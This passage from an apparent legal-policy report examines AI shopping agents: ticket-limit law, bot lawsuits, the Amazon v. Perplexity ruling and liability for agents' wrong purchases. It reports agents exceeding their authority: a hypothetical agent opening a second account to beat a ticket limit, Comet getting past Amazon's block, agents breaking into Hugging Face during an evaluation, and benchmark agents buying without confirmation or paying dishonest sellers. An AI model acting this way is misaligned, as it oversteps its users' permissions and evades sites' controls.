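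His position would be worse if two relatives dropped out and he sold their tickets. The ban on selling covers anyone who could have controlled the circumvention. That arguably includes a user who can stop his agent at any time, even if he did not know what it was doing.

The FTC is unlikely to pursue anyone over four extra tickets, since the brokers it has sued bought tens of thousands or more. But one operator's agents could together reach that scale. If 100,000 people sent agents to a sale and 5% of the agents each bought four extra tickets through a second account, they would take 20,000 tickets beyond the limit, although no user was scalping. An operator can prevent this by not letting its agents open accounts without the user's approval. When an agent reaches a purchase limit, it should buy only what the limit allows, or buy nothing and ask the user.

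## Suing the makers of bots and agents

Sites cannot sue under the BOTS Act, so a site that wants to stop a bot's maker has to sue under more general laws. Over the past 25 years, sites have tried trespass, contract, copyright and anti-hacking law, with mixed results. Amazon's suit against Perplexity is the first in which a US appeals court has applied the anti-hacking law to an AI agent.

### Trespass on a server

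In 1999, the auction comparison site Bidder's Edge was sending bots to eBay about 100,000 times a day to copy its listings. eBay blocked 169 network addresses, and Bidder's Edge switched to others. eBay then sued for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone else's movable property, in this case eBay's servers.

Bidder's Edge's bots made up at most 1.53% of the requests eBay received. In May 2000, a federal judge in California still granted eBay a preliminary injunction, which holds until a court decides the case. He reasoned that Bidder's Edge was using capacity that belonged to eBay, and that if he allowed this, other companies would do the same and together they could overload the site.

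Before the suit, eBay had been willing to let Bidder's Edge search its site whenever a Bidder's Edge user entered a query. Talks between the two companies failed largely because Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings in advance. A shopping agent's searches are closer to what eBay was ready to accept, since the agent usually visits a site because a user has just asked for something.

The trespass claim became harder to win in 2003, when the California Supreme Court ruled against Intel. Intel had sued a former employee for sending critical emails to thousands of its staff. The court held that Intel had to show that the emails damaged its computers or interfered with how they worked, and that the staff's lost time did not count. An agent that buys one pair of shoes burdens a server about as much as a person does, so a shop would need evidence that agents were slowing its site down.

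### Copyright and broken terms

RMG Technologies sold ticket brokers a program that searched Ticketmaster's site and reserved seats automatically. In October 2007, a federal judge granted Ticketmaster a preliminary injunction on several grounds. The judge found that RMG had probably broken a contract, because it used the site knowing that the terms banned automated programs. RMG had also probably violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted work, because its program got past the CAPTCHAs on Ticketmaster's site and the judge counted the site's pages as copyrighted work.

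Her remaining ground was copyright infringement. A computer copies every web page it opens into its memory, and Ticketmaster's terms permitted this only for personal use without bots, so copies that broke the terms infringed copyright. On this reasoning, if a shop's terms barred anyone under 13, a child who opened its home page would infringe the shop's copyright.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, rejected a similar argument in *MDY v. Blizzard* in 2010. MDY had sold about 120,000 licenses for Glider, the World of Warcraft bot, and taken in $3.5 million. Blizzard argued that players who ran Glider broke the game's terms, lost their license and so infringed copyright each time they loaded the game. The court held that a player who uses a bot breaks a promise to Blizzard but does not infringe its copyright by doing so. Otherwise, a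 software company could turn any behavior it disliked into infringement by banning it in the license.

Blizzard won on circumvention instead, because its scanner, Warden, controlled access to the live game world with its sights and sounds, and MDY sold a program that evaded the scanner. The judges also sent back for trial Blizzard's claim that MDY had wrongfully interfered with its contracts with players by selling them a tool for breaking those contracts.

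### Blizzard against Bossland

Honorbuddy, a bot from the German company Bossland, took over much of Glider's market. Blizzard began suing Bossland in German courts in 2011, and in January 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for Blizzard under unfair competition law. The court treated selling World of Warcraft bots as deliberate obstruction of Blizzard's business, because the bots evaded the game's protections and spoiled the game for honest players. Blizzard did not have to show that Bossland had copied anything or broken into a computer.

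Blizzard also sued Bossland in California in 2016. Bossland argued that the court had no authority over a German company, and stopped defending itself after the court rejected that argument. The court awarded Blizzard $200 for each of 42,818 US sales, or about $8.6 million, plus legal fees.

### A user's permission and a site's refusal

Players ran Glider and Honorbuddy on their own accounts, against the publisher's wishes. In the CFAA cases, a company itself visited a site and claimed that it needed only the users' permission, or no permission at all.

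Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. In 2008, with its users' consent, it began sending invitations through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched to another. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2016 that Power had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after receiving the letter. The judges compared the company to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and is thrown out of the bank, and who cannot then rely on his friend's permission to go back in.

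LinkedIn tried the same approach against hiQ, which copied public profiles to predict which employees might quit, though hiQ sued first to keep its access. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available data is not access "without authorization". Anyone could open those profiles, so there was no access control to bypass. But LinkedIn eventually won under its user agreement, partly because hiQ's contractors had made fake accounts.

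### What the winners got

| Suit | Result | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|
| eBay v. Bidder's Edge | Injunction in 2000, settlement in 2001 | Bidder's Edge closed in 2001 |
| Ticketmaster v. RMG | Injunction in 2007, default judgment of $18.2 million in 2008 | Brokers continued with other programs |
| MDY v. Blizzard | $6.5 million award, whose copyright basis failed on appeal | Glider closed in 2009 |
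| Blizzard v. Bossland | German ruling and US judgment of about $8.7 million, both in 2017 | Bossland dropped its Blizzard bots later that year |
| Facebook v. Power Ventures | $79,640.50 and a permanent injunction in 2017 | Power had closed in 2011 |
| hiQ v. LinkedIn | Agreed judgment of $500,000 and a permanent injunction in 2022 | hiQ had already ceased business |

Bidder's Edge paid eBay an undisclosed sum. There is little public evidence that the other plaintiffs who won collected much, and most of the defendants who lost were small companies that had closed or given up defending themselves.

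The suits did more to shut down individual products than to stop people from using bots. Glider was on sale for almost four years before it closed, and players could soon use Honorbuddy instead. Wiseguy Tickets kept buying thousands of seats after Ticketmaster won its case against RMG.

AI operators are easier to sue than bot makers. Meta has a known address and plenty of money, and a court order could end Muse's visits to a site, at least until other agents took its place. But a large operator can afford to contest a suit for years, whereas Bossland and RMG stopped contesting theirs in the US.

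### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a browser that runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon when the user asks. According to the Ninth Circuit's August 4 opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the user's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the Assistant follows them in the browser.

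Amazon therefore receives page requests from the user's computer, under the user's own account. According to the description of the technology that the judges accepted, Perplexity's servers receive pictures of the pages but do not contact Amazon.

In November 2024, an earlier Perplexity shopping tool, Buy with Pro, placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed, according to the complaint as reported by Retail Insight Network. Perplexity would have been the customer for those orders, which would have made it much harder to argue that someone else was using Amazon's site.

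### Warnings, a block and a new version

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. In August 2025, Amazon found the Assistant using the store anyway. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) wrote that it had then contacted Perplexity's chief business officer and explained that agents must operate openly.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports what Amazon alleges happened next. The executive replied that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity's marketing described it that way. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained to the chief executive twice more in September and sued in November.

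The main factual dispute concerns the user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to send one that would show Amazon when the Assistant was active, and Amazon says Perplexity passed Comet off as Google Chrome. The resemblance could be innocent, since Comet is built on the same open-source code as Chrome, and browsers built on that code usually send similar strings. The more damaging accusation is that Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon blocked the Assistant. The companies disagree about this, and the appeals court did not resolve it.

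In its complaint, Amazon compares Perplexity to a burglar who uses "code rather than a lockpick", and Perplexity accused Amazon of "bullying" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

### The March injunction

Amazon sued under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred the Assistant from Amazon and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected there. She had told the parties beforehand that it was a close call.

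Chesney's reasoning closely followed *Power Ventures*. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, she thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Toward this, Chesney counted the many hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

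The injunction never took full effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold on March 17, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the June 11 hearing, the three judges sounded skeptical of Perplexity's case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026), but they ruled in its favor eight weeks later.

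### Why the user, and not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon

Under the CFAA, Amazon must first prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer. The Ninth Circuit found that Amazon would probably fail to prove this, so it did not decide whether Amazon could deny access that its customers had permitted, or whether the employees' hours counted as a loss.

The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or a company. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the court had to decide who had used it to enter Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Smith held that the user entered Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not enter them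 by receiving screenshots and sending instructions alone.

Amazon objected that Power Ventures had also acted for its users and had still lost. Smith answered that the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether it had permission. He admitted that their description implied access. His reading leaves *Power Ventures* in force, so an operator that does enter a site's computers after the site has told it to stay away may still be breaking federal law.

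The precedent Perplexity favored was also an imperfect fit, because it involved a browser extension that only recorded data, while the Assistant clicks and buys. In that case, a lower court ruled in 2022 that the company BrandTotal did not access Facebook's computers when its extension recorded what Facebook had already sent to users.

Smith found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The rule applies in Amazon's civil suit because the same words in the CFAA also define a crime. Congress meant the Act to stop people from breaking into computers, and Amazon's reading would have extended it far beyond that. It might also have made Perplexity's customers criminals. If the Assistant's visit were a crime by Perplexity, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy batteries could be guilty of aiding that crime.

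The ruling on California's law is less convincing. That law also covers anyone who, without permission, "causes to be accessed" a computer, which seems to describe a company whose servers send the Assistant instructions for each page. Smith acknowledged that the state law might be broader but still held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. He did not explain at any length why Perplexity does not also cause that access.

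### Weak evidence of harm

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must also show that it will probably suffer harm that money cannot repair. Amazon submitted statements that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. The judges considered this too abstract, because customers had chosen to use the Assistant and might not blame Amazon for the Assistant's choices. They contrasted Amazon's claim with an earlier case in which customs officers held up goods that a company had already promised to new customers.

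Amazon's evidence about security was also weak. Perplexity argued that it had fixed any security flaws that existed, and that Amazon's expert could not reproduce all those reported. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. The judges accepted that the Assistant might introduce some security risk, but did not think it was enough to justify the order.

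This part of the ruling might not help the next operator. A site would have much better evidence than Amazon offered in 2026 if it could show a burst of fraudulent orders through one agent, or the theft of customers' passwords from an operator.

### What the court left open

Smith limited the ruling to the facts of the case and the meaning of "access" under these two laws. He expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and interference with contracts. He also left open whether an operator could control an agent so closely that the operator itself would be accessing the site.

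According to a footnote, Amazon may still use its terms of service to control how customers use its store. It can therefore close the account of a customer who sends the Assistant there, which would hurt the customer more than it would hurt Perplexity.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns in its headline that the user might now be the one who breaks the hacking law, the CFAA. The risk looks small for someone who shops through her own account, because the Ninth Circuit wrote in *Power Ventures* that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. The risk could be greater if Amazon closed her account and told her personally to stay out, and she then sent the Assistant back through a relative's account.

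### The best case for Amazon

Amazon's best argument is that users do not always decide to visit Amazon. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* describes an example from Amazon's request for a rehearing, in which a user tells the Assistant only to "order paper towels". Perplexity's software chooses the store, logs in with her saved password and clicks through to the order. Amazon argues that Perplexity made every decision in that case, including the decision to visit Amazon.

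This is a weakness in the ruling, which treats the user as the visitor regardless of how much she decided. But she gave the Assistant her Amazon password, so she presumably expected it to shop there at least sometimes. A rule based on the wording of her request would also be hard to apply. The same clicks by the same software would be lawful if she had said "order paper towels from Amazon" and illegal if she had said only "order paper towels".

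Amazon also argues that businesses may normally choose which intermediaries they deal with. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson compared shopping agents to delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fairly describes how business partners usually behave, but it does not show that ignoring a refusal is hacking. A restaurant that objects to a delivery app would more naturally turn to contract or unfair competition law.

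Groups representing retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs in the appeal. Their members have much at stake because a rule for Amazon's store would apply equally to a newspaper's subscriber pages or an airline's booking system.

### The best case for Perplexity

Perplexity compared Comet to an ordinary browser. Its brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, argued that when someone opens Amazon in Safari, nobody says that Apple has visited the store. Safari can also fill in the user's address and card number at checkout. The comparison works well for the path the data takes, but less well for the decisions, because Safari does not choose what to buy.

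*Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and other outsiders who supported Perplexity, gave the explanation that the judges found clearest. It set out step by step which computer sends what to which, and the opinion quotes its conclusion that Perplexity's servers "never directly access Amazon's servers". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group, also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

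Perplexity also argued that even if it did access Amazon, the account holders had authorized it to see their own information. The court did not need to rely on this argument. Orin Kerr, a law professor who specializes in computer crime, defended a similar principle in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). He argued that a password is the barrier that matters, and that someone who logs in as the account holder's agent, doing what she wants, shares her authorization. He regarded CAPTCHAs and blocked network addresses as obstacles that slow access without making it unauthorized. On Kerr's view, Comet's visits would be lawful wherever Perplexity's computers were, but *Power Ventures* is precedent against that view in the Ninth Circuit.

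McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, thought the appeals court had replaced a bad precedent with a better one. He had called Chesney's order a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. He noted that the judges did not overturn *Power Ventures* and that Perplexity might still lose on other grounds.

Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy's post appeared, was less sure that the ruling would hold up well. He saw a conflict with *Ticketmaster v. RMG*. As he understands that case, brokers ran RMG's program themselves while RMG relayed their requests through its own network addresses, and Ticketmaster still won against RMG. Courts may now examine every detail of how an operator helps its users to find what Goldman calls an "undefined and currently invisible line". That would be expensive for operators, and judges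 could easily rule differently on similar products.

### An agent on the operator's own computers

The ruling on Comet may not protect Meta, because Muse sends its requests to shops from Meta's computers. The fact that helped Perplexity most was that Comet's requests came from the user's own computer.

A court could therefore find that Meta accesses the shop, and would then have to consider whether Meta had permission. Under *Power Ventures*, the user's consent would not be enough once the shop had clearly told Meta to stay away. Meta declined Amazon's request to be left out of Muse, and Meta's situation resembles Facebook's dispute with Power more closely than Comet's does.

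Meta would still have good arguments. The rule of lenity and the worry about turning customers into accomplices would apply to its case too. Muse also buys what its user has asked for, whereas Power was sending invitations to promote its own service. But the CFAA makes no exception for helpful visits. Goldman also points to *Cablevision*, a case about a cable company that offered customers a video recorder on its own equipment. An appeals court in New York held in 2008 that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. A court could likewise hold that Muse's user makes the visit, wherever the machine is. However, *Cablevision* was about copyright, and its customers chose each program, whereas a user may let Muse choose the shop.

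If an operator's liability depended on where the browser runs, the law would draw a strange distinction. A woman could use an agent on her laptop to buy shoes without making its operator a hacker, but the operator might face criminal charges if the agent made the same purchase through a data center. The shop would receive the same order and suffer the same harm, if any, either way. Operators would also have a reason to move their agents onto users' computers, where sites have more trouble telling them apart from ordinary customers.

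A local browser would not make an operator completely safe, because Smith left open whether an operator that controlled the agent closely enough could be liable. Perplexity's servers already direct the Assistant from page to page, and he did not say how much more control liability would require.

### Back in the lower court

On August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before 11 judges. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the panel had ignored the lower court's findings of fact and refused to follow one of the Ninth Circuit's precedents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on September 10, which left the August ruling in place.

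The suit continues because the appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. Amazon says that what Perplexity told the judges did not match how its servers worked. Amazon has not yet proved this, but if it does, it may be able to reopen the question of access, because the ruling depends on the earlier description of the technology.

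Constantin observes that Amazon is now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon's customers have agreed to its Conditions of Use, which ban unauthorized agents. Writing the software does not by itself bind Perplexity to that agreement. But Amazon could argue, as Blizzard did against MDY, that Perplexity knowingly gives people a tool for breaking their contracts.

Amazon could easily show that Perplexity knew about its rules, because it had pointed them out so many times. Proving damage would be harder. Blizzard said it spent $940,000 a year answering complaints about bots, and Glider was the most popular of them. If Amazon lost $3 in advertising revenue on each purchase made through Comet, 100,000 purchases would cost it $300,000, which is very little for a company of its size. Amazon would mainly want a court order keeping the Assistant out, and for that it would need better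 evidence of harm than it gave the Ninth Circuit.

### Newer suits

Reddit is also relying on its terms in a suit against Anthropic, whose bots it says visited the site more than 100,000 times without permission. In September 2026, Judge Trina Thompson refused to keep Reddit's five claims in federal court and found that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The claims include breach of contract and trespass to chattels, the theory eBay used in 2000. The ruling settles which court will hear the case, but Reddit still has to prove its claims. The case concerns bots that gathered text for Anthropic itself, so Anthropic cannot argue that a user was the real visitor.

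OpenAI faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A public interest law group sued in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for its user, since no customer had asked for the break-in. But the CFAA covers only intentional access, and OpenAI could argue that it never meant its agents to leave the test.

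## Deciding who pays when an agent's transaction goes wrong

When a court treats an agent as its user's tool, it decides that the user visited the site, but not who pays for a wrong order. Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy two refundable tickets to a play for at most $300 in total. The agent buys four non-refundable tickets at $130 each and charges $520 to her credit card. She can use only two, so she wastes $260. If she falls ill before the play, she loses the whole $520, whereas she could have returned refundable tickets.

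Who should pay depends partly on why the transaction went wrong. The agent may have misunderstood its user, perhaps because she mentioned two friends who had already seen the play. The theater's page may have manipulated the agent by preselecting four seats and hiding the refund terms. A thief may have hijacked the agent to get tickets for himself. Or the agent may have broken the theater's limit of two tickets per customer by opening a second account on its own initiative.

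### How often agents misread their users

Agents rarely get a simple order wrong. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) gave models instructions that only one listing on a page satisfied, and the newest models at the time made almost no errors. They did worse when one listing was only slightly better than the rest. Claude 4.0 failed 28.7% of the time to pick a listing rated a tenth of a star above the others.

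Real shoppers leave more of their wishes unstated. *EComAgentBench* (2026) split each shopper's wishes among her request, a description of her and her answers to the agent's questions. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 57.1% of the 662 tasks. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight freely downloadable models in 100 shopping trials each, and they ended with exactly the right cart 30% to 57% of the time. Qwen3.5-35B met shoppers' goals most often but tended to buy too much. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the best agents of late 2026 probably do better.

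Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested a situation closer to the ticket case. They offered sixteen models a suitable item of clothing or hotel room and changed one detail at a time, such as the price or the return policy. When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit, the models went ahead with the purchase only 0.4% of the time. They were much less careful about non-refundable hotel rooms, holding back 81% of the time when told to buy only if certain, and only 10% of the time when told to just buy the best match.

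These shoppers had not asked for a refundable room, so the test does not measure how often agents ignore that request. It does suggest that agents treat a price limit as firm but will often accept a final sale unless the user warns them. Overspending, such as paying $520 against a $300 limit, is therefore the less common of the two errors.

The product built around a model also matters. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested assistants on errands in a simulated world of businesses. When shipping pushed a total over the user's budget, a model with only a one-sentence instruction paid and reported it afterwards. An assistant called Fo, which adds detailed instructions and checks, stopped at the checkout. In situations that gave the assistants a reason to do something the user had not agreed to, Fo avoided it 94% of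 the time, compared with 59% to 75% for the plain models. Fo's maker, Wajo, ran the test, and most of these situations involved messages and private details rather than money.

Agents can also buy without confirming the details with the shopper, or after the shopper has said no. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), these two mistakes made up nearly 80% of the errors Claude 4 Sonnet made at the moment of purchase.

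### How often sellers manipulate them

Some websites use dark patterns, designs that trick visitors into choices that benefit the site. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shop that slips a paid service into the cart. *DECEPTICON* (2025) describes six kinds of trick, one of which is putting obstacles in front of the cheaper option. Plain persuasion also works on AI models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an experiment with 126,000 conversations in which well-known persuasion techniques raised the models' compliance with requests from 35.3% to 51.3%.

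The newest figures on payments come from *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, November 2026). It gave twelve models 80 tasks each, in which they used real cryptocurrency to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Of the 960 runs, 175 failed. When a seller asked for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. When a seller asked for more than the listed price, the agent paid in 60 of 343 cases.

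Results varied widely between models. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of the 80 tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers. Each model attempted each task once, through a service run by the researchers' company. The researchers planted the dishonest sellers, so the failure rates are better for comparing models than for predicting what happens to real shoppers.

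Sellers who use AI agents may deceive buyers without meaning to. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents selling software tools exaggerated what the tools could do, though they were told only to compete. With one seller model, the claims became so inflated that buying agents chose tools by their position in the list.

### Does the order bind the user?

In the United States, the theater probably has a valid contract for four tickets. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is law in Washington, D.C., and every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*). The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that also applies in New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *From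 Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably make binding purchases for their users.

The woman could object that she gave permission only for two refundable tickets. But under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, a human assistant's order would bind her even if he had ignored her instructions, as long as she had led the theater to think he could buy whatever he chose. Lawyers call this apparent authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that such rules exist because sellers could not trust agents if buyers could keep the good deals and reject the bad ones. The theater saw her name and a working card, and had no way to know about her limit.

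A person can make a human assistant pay for ignoring instructions, because the assistant owes a duty to follow them. An AI agent has no money and owes no duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that somebody else must therefore take on the agent's duty. If the law treats the user as the principal but gives nobody that duty, the user bears a risk that someone with a human assistant could pass on.

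The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result surprises her. UNCITRAL (2025) lists facts that can help a court identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. The woman chose the errand and gets the tickets, but the operator controls most of how the agent works. The Model Law does not affect any claim she may have against the operator.

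Article 7 also lets the two sides agree on a different rule, so a shop could use its terms to hold customers responsible for whatever their agents order, as Williams-Sonoma's terms already try to do. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting terms for companies that deal with each other through automated systems (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). Someone buying theater tickets can't negotiate terms the way those companies can.

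Article 8, an optional part of the Model Law, gives users more protection. The theater could not rely on the order if the woman could not reasonably have expected it and the theater knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. An order for 400 seats might meet the second condition, but an order for four would look normal to the theater.

### Canceling an order made by mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets a person cancel an order if she made an error while dealing with a seller's automated system and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must tell the seller promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The rule would protect her if she typed 4 instead of 2 at a checkout with no confirmation page.

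The rule may not cover her agent's error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that users can reverse a purchase if the AI agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the mistake. But the official comment on the Act limits the rule to human error and leaves software errors mainly to the general law of mistake. A court would probably follow the comment.

Another part of section 10 could become more useful as signed payment mandates spread. It applies when both sides have agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can cancel an order containing an error the procedure would have caught. If the theater had agreed to check mandates and then ignored one that specified two refundable tickets, the woman could argue that she has the right to cancel.

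Under general US contract law, a party can usually cancel a deal over its own mistake only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. This rule is hard to apply when programs trade for both sides. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this difficulty in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2017, a fault cut its software off from outside prices, and the exchange automatically made some customers buy ether from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

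The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known or expected, because the programs themselves could not know anything. He had not chosen the fallback price to exploit other people's mistakes, so B2C2 won. One judge dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

If a contract at 250 times the market rate can be valid, a purchase of four theater tickets at the normal price surely can be too. But the programs in that case always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so it made sense to look at what the programmer intended, whereas an AI agent's developer cannot foresee each order it will place.

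A mandate would help the woman here too. If the order for four tickets arrived with her signed instruction to buy two, the theater would have reason to know about the mistake. But this gives sellers a reason not to accept mandates, since a seller that never sees the buyer's limits can't be at fault for overlooking them.

The law is tougher on a company whose own software makes the mistake. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after he had flown, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*).

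The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning could help the woman. Under it, if the theater's chatbot had told her agent that the tickets were refundable, the theater would be responsible for that statement. If her own agent had reported "two refundable tickets booked", and she had relied on this and missed a chance to cancel, she could make a similar claim against the agent's operator.

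### Disputing the payment

In the United States, a credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized charges. But a charge is unauthorized only if someone used the card without the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from the charge. The woman gave the agent her card, and she plans to use two of the tickets.

The rules for debit cards are harsher. If a customer gives someone her card and he spends more than she allowed, she is liable until she tells the bank that he no longer has her permission. Regulators wrote this rule with relatives and co-workers in mind, but banks will probably apply it to AI agents. She has a much better claim if a thief hijacked the agent, because a payment counts as unauthorized if the thief got access through fraud. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports that the bank must normally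 reach a preliminary decision within ten business days and a final one within 45 days.

Card networks also have their own rules for chargebacks, in which the customer's bank takes a payment back from the seller. The rules allow a chargeback when, for example, the goods never arrive or do not match their description, but the theater delivered exactly the tickets the agent ordered. According to *RAILS* (2026), existing dispute rules have no category for an agent that buys the wrong thing from an honest seller, and nobody has past data on how often this happens.

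The woman might still tell her bank that she never authorized the charge. The theater would then have to prove that she did, or pay for an error made by software it did not choose. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that payment protocols sign the transaction but not the decision behind it, and that the only record of the terms displayed may be the agent's own. That record belongs to the operator, which has an interest in the outcome. A theater could protect itself by saving a copy of the page it served.

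Card networks' agent programs help mainly by preventing some errors and improving the evidence. When Visa announced its program in 2025, it said that data about each purchase would let it enforce the user's conditions and help manage disputes. A card number capped at $300 would have blocked the $520 charge but allowed two non-refundable tickets for $260. Better evidence also does not settle who pays when the card, the agent and the seller are all genuine.

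Operators' terms usually leave the loss with the user. For example, OpenAI's 2025 terms for individuals in the United States limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. A woman on a free plan who lost $260 could therefore recover at most $100. For orders through Instant Checkout, OpenAI left returns and customer service to the shop.

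### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim against the operator, the woman would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. Blycha and colleagues argue that an operator cannot call such errors unforeseeable. The legal test is whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and there are published cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

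Test results could strengthen her case. In the payment tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for the same data, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. An operator that knew this and still let Sonnet 5.5 spend money without checking its receipts could hardly claim to have been careful.

US courts often reject negligence claims over purely financial losses, especially when the two sides have a contract. A lawyer would also cost her more than $260, so such a claim is realistic only if many users sue together.

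The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A software maker has to pay for harm from a defect even if the maker was careful, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help with the tickets. It might help a man who told his agent about a nut allergy and was hospitalized after eating what it ordered.

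The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

### Who could pay for the four tickets

Suppose the woman goes to the play with one friend and nobody else wants the two extra seats.

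| Who pays | How this could happen | Size of the loss | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The order binds her and nobody offers a refund | $260, or $520 if she cannot go | A $300 card limit, and an instruction to ask before any final sale |
| Operator | It promises refunds, or a new law makes it pay | $260, unless its terms cap the amount | Comparing the order with her request before paying |
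| Theater | It gives a refund, or her bank reverses the charge | $260, or $520 if the bank reverses all of it | Stating the number of seats and refund terms clearly, and allowing time to cancel |
| Card issuer | It treats the charge as unauthorized and cannot recover the money from the theater | $470 to $520, since she owes at most $50 | Enforcing her limit |

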